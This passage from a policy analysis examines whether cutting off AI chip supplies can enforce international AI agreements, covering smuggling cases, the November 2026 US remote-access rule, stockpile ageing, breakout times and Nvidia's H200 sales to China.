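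That case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant in the case, according to Fortune (2026).

Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over an alleged $300 million of servers sent through the same two countries with false paperwork. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that report their location, investigators reconstructed these diversions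 from shipping and payment records months or years later. The alleged exports in the Los Angeles case had begun almost three years before the charges, which is enough time to complete several forbidden training runs.

### The route through Southeast Asia

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS could count only chips that documents mentioned by name, so these figures are better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

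Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI bases its figure of $3 billion in smuggled chips on this gap, though countries often record the same trade differently.

Companies routinely bill chips to one country and ship them to another, which makes diversion harder to detect. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips operate there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. An official looking for a smuggled shipment has to find it among thousands of lawful ones whose destination also differs from the buyer's address.

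Better enforcement would help, because chip smuggling has continued partly as a result of how little the United States has spent on stopping it. The Center for a New American Security calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls.

### Renting chips abroad

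Until November 2026, Chinese companies often had no need to smuggle chips, because American rules restricted where a chip could go but generally allowed Chinese companies to use it remotely in a third country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to roughly 37,500 H100s. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power under contracts lasting five to seven years.

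ChinaTalk estimated that China could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate is more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk called this the most uncertain part of its count because cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their machines. It also doubted that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres.

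Evidence from Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that developers can train models on distant computing clusters. The chips in a cluster must exchange data constantly, so delays between them matter, but delays between the cluster and the engineers matter much less. Developers can even deliver their data by hand. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

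### The American rule of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) describes its aim as aligning controls on remote access with controls on physical shipments.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil addresses smuggling and also covers chips moved within those countries. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

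The worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies addresses renting. The rule sets it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. BIS adds together data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

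The rule also applies after a chip is sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers would need permission to later rent them to a Chinese company above the limit. A&O Shearman adds that the requirement covers a customer in another country that trains models for a Chinese user. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt unless they generate text, images, audio, video or software.

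Enforcement still depends on what the exporter knows and what the data centre is willing to disclose. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. The threat to restrict future supplies to existing providers resembles a sanctions snapback, because it gives a data centre that wants newer chips a reason to give up its Chinese customers. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs may prefer to keep those customers.

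The legal status of older contracts is unclear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese companies were lawful. The same rule formally removes the licence requirement for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. A Chinese company that can no longer rent the chips to train a model may therefore still be able to get a finished model from abroad.

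### When a leak is large enough to matter

How much these leaks matter depends on how much computing power a violator needs. One smuggler described in news reports arranged an order for 2,400 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than six years on those chips alone, compared with ninety days on 64,000. A state that relied on dealers of this size would have to combine dozens of orders, connect the machines and keep them running without Nvidia's help.

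But smuggling into China is no longer small by that standard. Epoch AI's median estimate of the total is about ten times the number of chips needed for such a run. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two runs at once if every chip had reached the same buyer. Brokers probably spread them among many customers, though, and the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

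A stricter agreement would be much easier to break with smuggled chips. At full speed, about 130 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, and the 2,400 in the smuggler's order could reach it in under five. Even a data centre just below the new American limit on renting could reach it in about two weeks, although it would need some 21 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

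Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability, which has the same effect as a stricter limit. If they cut the requirement for a Grok 4-sized breach by a factor of ten, a violator would need about 6,400 H100s, fewer than the roughly 10,000 involved in one alleged smuggling case on Epoch AI's list. Enforcement that is good enough when an agreement begins could become too weak within a few years, even if no more chips leak than before.

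### Weighing the six criteria

A chip cut-off is easier to enforce than an oil embargo in most respects, but harder than exclusion from the dollar.

**Who must agree.** The United States can stop most direct sales of finished AI chips by itself, whereas China alone could sustain Iran's oil trade. But preventing resale requires help from every country the chips might pass through. Singapore has offered to facilitate American checks but says it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Financial sanctions get foreign cooperation more easily because banks everywhere fear losing their accounts in New York. The United States could apply some of this pressure to chip smuggling by threatening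 banks that handle the payments.

The main advantage of chip sanctions over oil and financial sanctions is that advanced chips are harder to replace. One country's oil can replace another's with little difficulty, and a state under financial sanctions can still pay its bills in yuan. A state that loses access to Nvidia has no equivalent supplier, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The claim that dependence makes the penalty strong is therefore largely right about the best new chips. Dependence does less to stop smuggling, because a shortage of substitutes also raises the price that buyers will pay smugglers.

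Chips are easier to hide than oil. A very large tanker carries about 2 million barrels, worth $120 million at $60 a barrel. One smuggler's 2,400 H100s were worth the same amount and would fill about 300 standard servers, which could fit in a few lorries. CNAS reports that smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys. Serial numbers make chips countable, but they help only if someone checks them after the sale. Financial networks record each payment, although front companies can disguise who is paying.

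Banks can enforce financial sanctions within days by refusing payments. Oil sanctions take longer because the seller can store its output and sell cargoes already at sea. In April 2026, analysts cited by Dawn estimated that Iran could go up to two months without any exports before it had to cut production. A chip cut-off stops new sales immediately, but it may take much longer to affect AI development because the chips already installed keep working.

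Withholding chips hurts the country imposing the penalty more directly than oil or financial sanctions do. The United States bought almost no Iranian oil, so its main risk from the oil sanctions was a higher world price, which was one reason it exempted large buyers in 2018. Financial sanctions do the United States little harm at first, but over time they encourage other countries to avoid the dollar, and Russia and China have both built their own payment-messaging systems. When a country withholds chips, its own companies lose sales, as Nvidia did in 2025, and a recipient such as China can retaliate by withholding rare earths. The firms and voters hurt by this can press the government to relent.

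Losing new AI chips would do less immediate damage to a population than losing oil revenue or access to banks. Oil exports make up about a quarter of Iran's economy, according to Clingendael. Human Rights Watch reported in *Maximum Pressure* (2019) that American sanctions had restricted Iranians' access to medicine despite formal exemptions, because banks and companies avoided even permitted trade. A chip cut-off could still harm hospitals and universities in the target country, and the harm would grow as they came to rely on AI.

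The November rule has also affected countries it does not target. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that it could raise the cost of Thai data centres and favour American cloud companies, which can use the exemption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel that lack prior American approval. Closing the routes that a violator uses means imposing checks on the many businesses that use them lawfully.

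## How fast does a stockpile weaken the penalty?

A state planning to break an AI agreement could buy extra chips first and use them once deliveries stop. Belfield thinks this would not work for long. He argues that new chips make older ones out of date within years or even months, so a company that cannot keep buying new ones can no longer compete at the frontier.

A state that loses access to new chips falls behind other developers, but its old chips still do as much work as before, and better training methods let it train better models on them. A stockpile could therefore be a poor way to keep up with other states and still be enough to build one forbidden model.

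*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper hardware and better methods. The access effect is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from a fixed budget, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, anyone with $5 could match the 2017 result, but the leaders had already surpassed it.

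A chip cut-off blocks only part of this progress. The state can no longer buy cheaper and faster hardware, but it can still read research papers, study published models and improve its own methods.

### A model of an ageing stockpile

A simple model shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a state has a stock of chips when its deliveries stop, and each year a fraction *d* of them fails. The states that keep their access multiply their computing power by *g* each year. Algorithmic progress multiplies what a given amount of computing power can achieve by *a*. If *a* is 3, a model that needs 100,000 chips this year needs about 33,000 next year. After *t* years:

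- The stock's size relative to the computing power of states with access is ((1 − d) / g)ᵗ times what it was at the start.
- The stock can do ((1 − d) × a)ᵗ times as much as it could at the start.

With illustrative values of *d* = 7 percent, *g* = 3 and *a* = 3, the state's relative position falls to about 10 percent of its original level after two years. If it began with a fifth of its rivals' computing power, it now has about a fiftieth. But in the same number of days, its stockpile could train a model that would originally have needed about 7.8 times as many chips.

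Belfield is right on the relative measure. With these values, the state's position halves every seven months. To keep pace for a year without deliveries, it would need to own 3.2 times as many chips as it was using on the day of the cut-off. Two years would require more than ten times as many, and few governments could afford to leave that much hardware idle.

On the absolute measure, the penalty weakens every year. A state with a tenth of the chips it now needs for a forbidden model would have enough after about two years and three months, even if it received no new ones.

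In the model, everyone has the same methods, but Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers keep some discoveries to themselves. A state without those discoveries would fall behind faster than in the model, and the performance it gets from its old chips would improve more slowly.

### Choosing realistic values

The best evidence is on growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power available from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Its estimates include a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Growth slowed to 2.6 times in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These are world figures. Computing power has probably grown faster in the states with the best access, because Epoch AI finds that China's share has shrunk.

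The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown even faster, by roughly five times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a stockpile's size relative to the largest runs would fall to between 3 and 4 percent of its starting value in two years.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. An earlier study, covering 2012 to 2019, found a total reduction of 97.7 percent, or about 1.7-fold each year. For language models, they cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a 3.2-fold reduction each year, but it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The illustrative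 value of 3 is therefore high relative to this evidence, most of which is old and concerns images.

The annual failure rate of 7 percent is an assumption. At that rate, half the chips would still work after nine and a half years. Changing the rate has little effect on the result, as the last row of the table shows.

| Case | d | g | a | Relative position after two years | Absolute capability after two years |
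|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 7% | 3 | 3 | 10% | 7.8 times |
| Slower growth and slower algorithmic progress | 7% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 14% | 2.5 times |
| Faster growth, moderate algorithmic progress | 7% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 8% | 5.4 times |
| Chip growth halted, algorithms still improving | 7% | 1 | 3 | 86% | 7.8 times |
| Chip growth and algorithms both halted | 7% | 1 | 1 | 86% | 0.9 times |
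| Many more failures | 20% | 3 | 3 | 7% | 5.8 times |

In the three cases where other states keep growing and failures stay at 7 percent, the stockpile loses between 86 and 92 percent of its relative position but gains in absolute capability. The size of that gain is much less certain than the size of the relative loss.

### Agreements that slow everyone down

Old chips fall behind mainly because other states keep buying new ones. If an agreement stops those states' stocks from growing, a stockpile loses relative position only as its own chips fail. It would keep 86 percent of that position after two years and 70 percent after five.

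The MIRI draft could have this effect, because its Executive Council could limit the world's production of chips. Such a limit would also leave a violator with less to lose. When computing power is tripling every year, a state that keeps its access receives new chips each year worth about twice its existing stock. If the total stays constant, it receives only replacements for failed chips, or 7 percent of its stock, so losing a year's deliveries would hardly matter.

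A violator would also have less competition. The other members would have promised not to train large models, so a state could build the most capable model in the world even with old chips.

The MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods, which would hold down *a*. If this worked perfectly, the stockpile would never become more capable. But research is probably harder to police than chip factories. If it continued while chip production stood still, the violator's chips would keep most of their relative position and could do nearly eight times as much after two years.

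Under the proposals by O'Keefe and Belfield, other states would keep adding computing power, so a state cut off from deliveries would quickly fall behind. A stockpile would therefore weaken the penalty less.

### A forbidden run in 29 days

Even a stockpile that ages quickly may last long enough for one training run. A state's breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, is the time it needs to complete a forbidden run with the chips it already has.

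Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. They would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the computation used for Grok 4, in about 29 days.

With the illustrative values above, the state would lose only about 9 percent of its relative position in those 29 days. During a cut-off as long as the 89-day ban on ZTE in 2018, it would lose about a quarter and could complete three such runs.

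The table applies the same calculation to runs of other sizes. It uses the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list for four of the agreements they compared. Two of those agreements, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both published in 2025, set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish within a year |
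|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | About 80 |
| Limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3 days | About 800 |
| Breakout example | 10²⁶ | 29 days | About 7,900 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | About 40,000 |
| Limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 289 days | About 79,000 |

The last column shows where a cut-off could still prevent a breach. A state with fewer than 7,900 H100s would need over a year for the 10²⁶ run, so other governments would have time to respond. This is one reason to deliver chips in instalments. But better training methods would shorten that time. With the illustrative values, a model that takes 29 days to train on 100,000 H100s at the time of the cut-off would take about ten days on the same chips one year later, and less than four days two years later.

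These times assume that all the chips are already working together. *A Narrow Path* would also limit the speed of any one cluster to the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would limit it to roughly 100,000. A violator that had respected such a limit would first have to connect several clusters, which takes time and might attract attention.

A violator's gain from a successful run depends on how it plans to use the model. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small lead can bring most of the rewards. An outdated model is worth little in such competition, so the threat of falling behind should deter a state whose main interest is commercial.

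The threat from a dangerous capability depends on whether a model has it at all. Pilz and colleagues expect such capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest developers, which could use their lead to prepare defences, for instance by finding and repairing software weaknesses before a weaker model exploits them. A cut-off would lengthen that lead. It would help less in biotechnology, where Pilz and colleagues think attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models.

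### Huawei's stocks of dies and memory

Huawei built up a large stock of foreign parts despite the American controls of 2019 and 2020. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of the controls. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two. TrendForce reports a lower estimate of over 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

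Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung rushed out 7 million of these stacks in December 2024, enough for about 875,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make only 805,000 AI chips of all types in 2025. They blame the rush partly on officials and journalists, who had discussed the coming controls for months.

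In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of the year and Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by mid-2026. They thought Chinese memory makers could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026, so Huawei's output would fall sharply unless it smuggled in more memory.

Huawei's output seems to have risen instead. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the company would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025:

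| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining Samsung stock, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues were about right on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but they did not foresee how long the foreign stock would last or that Huawei would design a chip that did not need this type of memory. That chip, the 950PR, suits the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the input, but is slower at generating the answer. Huawei therefore kept its chip production up partly by making a less versatile chip.

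In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026, so it supported production for one to two years after the December 2024 controls. This was long enough to finish several large training runs and to bring new Chinese memory production closer, though how much closer is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese makers could supply about 600,000 AI chips in 2026, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

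But the stockpile did not let Huawei keep up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China produced for it, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Stored parts become outdated, just as finished chips do. Most of the Samsung memory was of an older type that does not fit the 950DT, so Huawei could use it only in its previous design, the 910C. A stockpile of one part is also useful only if there are enough of the other parts. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could produce the dies.

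Chinese firms have also stockpiled chipmaking machines, which may matter more in the long run because a factory can keep making replacements for old chips. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American equipment controls six months late or not at all. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. The Chinese memory maker CXMT bought several years' supply in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but it was not added. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment that year, after buying almost none in 2022.

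These purchases weaken the claim that chips are hard to stockpile. Buyers stored parts for more than a million AI chips, many of them within a month. It is easier to defend the claim that stored chips soon become outdated, but how much that matters depends on which chips a state could get instead. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026 has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A state that could otherwise get only Chinese chips would therefore have good reason to keep four-year-old H100s.

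### How many chips each country holds

A supplier state needs to know the size of the recipient's stock to calculate a breakout time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten later gave figures of 20.2 million chips worldwide and 1.12 million in China. These are probably H100-equivalents too, because the ratio between them matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of the world's computing power.

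| Holder | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent of world computing power | Chips that ended up there since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| China | About 10 percent | Chips that ended up there since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | Epoch AI |
| All other countries | About 18 percent | The remainder | Calculated from the two rows above |
| Google alone | About 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25 percent | Chips owned at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
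| Chinese companies | Just over 5 percent | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

Adding the smuggled chips to the 1.12 million brings China's total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. That total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but a supplier state could cut off access to those.

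The true figure could be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data on large AI systems as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. But actual performance may be lower than these figures suggest. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed, as ChinaTalk explains, and Huawei's less mature software makes that speed harder to reach.

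This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion for China, because even the low estimate is 14 times the stock in the breakout example. Chinese companies had also imported H20 chips with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s before the United States stopped sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's smuggling study. In theory, those chips alone could complete the 10²⁶ run in 13 days at 40 percent use.

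Chips spread across many companies and cities are less useful for a single training run. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. China would need time to bring enough hardware together, and its government would have to take it from the companies using it.

China would also add to its stock after a cut-off. If all of Huawei's estimated 2026 output went to Chinese customers, and China received no other chips, its computing power would grow by about 40 percent in a year, even after 7 percent of the old chips failed. If the computing power of the states with access grew by a factor of 2.6, China's computing power relative to theirs would fall to about 55 percent of its original level. Without the Huawei chips, it would fall to 36 percent.

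Countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18 percent of the world's computing power, and few of them make AI chips. Some have too few chips for a large forbidden run. Cutting off those countries could prevent a breach as well as punish one, if it happened before they had built up a stockpile.

### Repairs, electricity and the demand for running models

Refusing repairs and spare parts to make the stockpile wear out faster would help a supplier only a little. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the gain. If they become 1.7 times as efficient, 41 percent would still have to fail. A state expecting a cut-off could also buy spare parts along with the chips.

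Withholding new hardware may do more to slow the gains from better methods. Pilz and colleagues note that some advances depend on hardware and software together. For example, much of the past improvement in AI hardware came from chips that could work with shorter, less precise numbers. A state would miss any advance that needed features its old chips lacked, so its *a* would probably be lower than everyone else's.

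Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation before it. A company paying for power every day might soon replace its older machines, which fits Belfield's point about staying competitive. A government that wants one forbidden model has less reason to care about the cost of electricity. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, the 29-day run would use about 70,000 megawatt-hours. At $100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $7 million, a tiny fraction of the roughly $3 billion that the chips would have cost at 2025 prices.

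The stockpile falls behind faster when the state uses it to run models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. After a year without deliveries, a stockpile would keep about 36 percent of its relative position in raw computing power but only 20 percent in its capacity to run agents.

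Better methods make up for part of this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, which the violator could not buy. But the violator could probably still serve a model of a given quality to more people each year, as long as they accepted a model worse than the newest foreign ones.

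Growing demand also makes a secret or forbidden run more disruptive at home. If half of the 100,000 H100s were busy providing AI services, the other half would need 58 days to complete the run. The government could cut that to 29 days by using every chip, but it would have to shut those services down for a month. The more its hospitals, banks and public offices relied on them, the harder the shutdown would be to carry out or hide.

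## Would states accept the bargain and stay dependent?

The threat to withdraw chips works only if the recipient wants foreign chips and continues to need them. A state that can replace them with its own has little to lose when deliveries stop. Analysts disagree about whether a supplier can keep a buyer dependent, and the best test so far is Nvidia's attempt to sell its H200 chip to China in 2026.

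### Does selling chips keep a buyer dependent?

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. According to Virginia Business, he argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so help American firms stay ahead. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei then earns less money to develop its next chip, and fewer engineers learn to write software for Huawei's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months on similar grounds.

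The opposing argument is that the threat of withdrawal drives buyers to build their own chips. A government that has lost its supply once, or has seen another lose it, will pay more for a supplier at home. The Congressional Research Service reports both arguments but notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms become more capable. China may therefore buy only what it cannot yet make, whatever the United States does.

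A snapback clause allows chip sales but threatens to end them if the recipient breaks the agreement. Each delivery would strengthen that penalty if Trump was right. His critics' view implies that the penalty would weaken from the day the parties signed, because the recipient would start preparing to do without the chips.

### The H200 terms of January 2026

The H200 does the arithmetic used in training about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. By late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. In January 2026 it began to review applications case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* give the conditions:

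- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer had to adopt export-compliance procedures, including screening its own customers.
- An independent tester in the United States had to check the chips' performance and security.
- The US government charged 25 percent.

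Financial Express describes the charge as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, while Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, describe it as a share of the revenue. These descriptions are compatible because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they have to enter the United States for testing.

None of these conditions limited the models a buyer could train. The United States offered access in return for money and some safeguards against military use. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

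The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, and its lawyer passed these on to American officials. A congressional committee made this public as evidence of lax enforcement, but in treaty negotiations a recipient would routinely comment on the terms. Suppliers have more reason to worry about a report that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite the screening.

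### Approved, sold and delivered

Published figures for these sales range from about 20,000 chips to nearly 900,000, because they count different things.

The highest figure comes from licensing records that BIS gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released them on 19 November 2026. The records cover applications up to 11 May. Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* reports that companies had asked to supply 3.44 million chips and that BIS had approved 879,868, in 21 applications. The records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Some applications also cover chips moving between or within other countries, so the total would not equal US exports even if every chip had moved.

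The four buyers the committee named account for less than a third of the approved chips. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000. Shepardson and Freifeld report that in July BIS also cleared a unit of ZTE, after banning the company in 2018.

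Deliveries were far smaller. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he was including Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

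Nvidia's licensed sales to China then rose to a reported $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This figure covers all Hopper chips, including the H200. In the previous quarter, such sales were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and so below $1 billion, since the company reported total revenue of $96.2 billion.

| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Quantity | Source |
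|---|---|---|---|
| To 11 May | Chips in licence applications to BIS | 3.44 million | Libnanews |
| To 11 May | Chips that BIS approved | 879,868 | Libnanews |
| 14 July | Exports so far | "Very few" | Shepardson and Freifeld |
| Mid-August | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | About 20,000 | Reuters |
| Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia's licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion, perhaps 80,000 chips | Financial Express; number of chips calculated |
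| November | Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Financial Express |

Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At $30,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2025, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. With the most it could have sold in the previous quarter, the total is about 110,000, an eighth of the number approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost $18 billion at that price, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales.

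The figures are therefore consistent. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips, Nvidia made several hundred thousand for Chinese customers, and perhaps a tenth of the approved number were sold. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Nvidia gave no reason. A licence does not oblige a company to sell, so a supplier state that promised chips in a treaty could not guarantee delivery by licensing exports alone.

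### The buyer's government said no

Before November, the main obstacle to Chinese firms buying Nvidia's H200 chips was the Chinese government. The firms had ordered more than two million by January, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). That month the government reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to buy just over 400,000 in total. But the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, still had to approve each purchase, and it approved very few.

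Regulators also wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and steered them towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts of power. All of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts, and a new cluster will not open until 2029, so permission to install the chips in Hong Kong was close to a refusal.

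The episode supports part of Trump's argument. Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough to order two million, so unrestricted sales would probably have taken business from Huawei. But the argument depended on the companies being free to buy the chips, and their government overruled them.

It gave up a large amount of computing power by doing so. The chips that BIS approved have about the same peak computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would have added nearly four-fifths to the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count in China. The threat of losing computing power may not deter a state that is willing to leave that much of it in warehouses.

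It is harder to say whether fear of a cut-off caused this. The United States withdrew the H20 in 2025 and then allowed it again, which gave Chinese planners good reason to distrust American supplies. But they might have protected Huawei even without that experience, as China has protected other industries. The difference matters for a snapback clause because a treaty that restrained the supplier could ease a recipient's fear of an arbitrary cut-off, but would not change an industrial policy that aims to replace imports anyway.

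### How far China can supply itself

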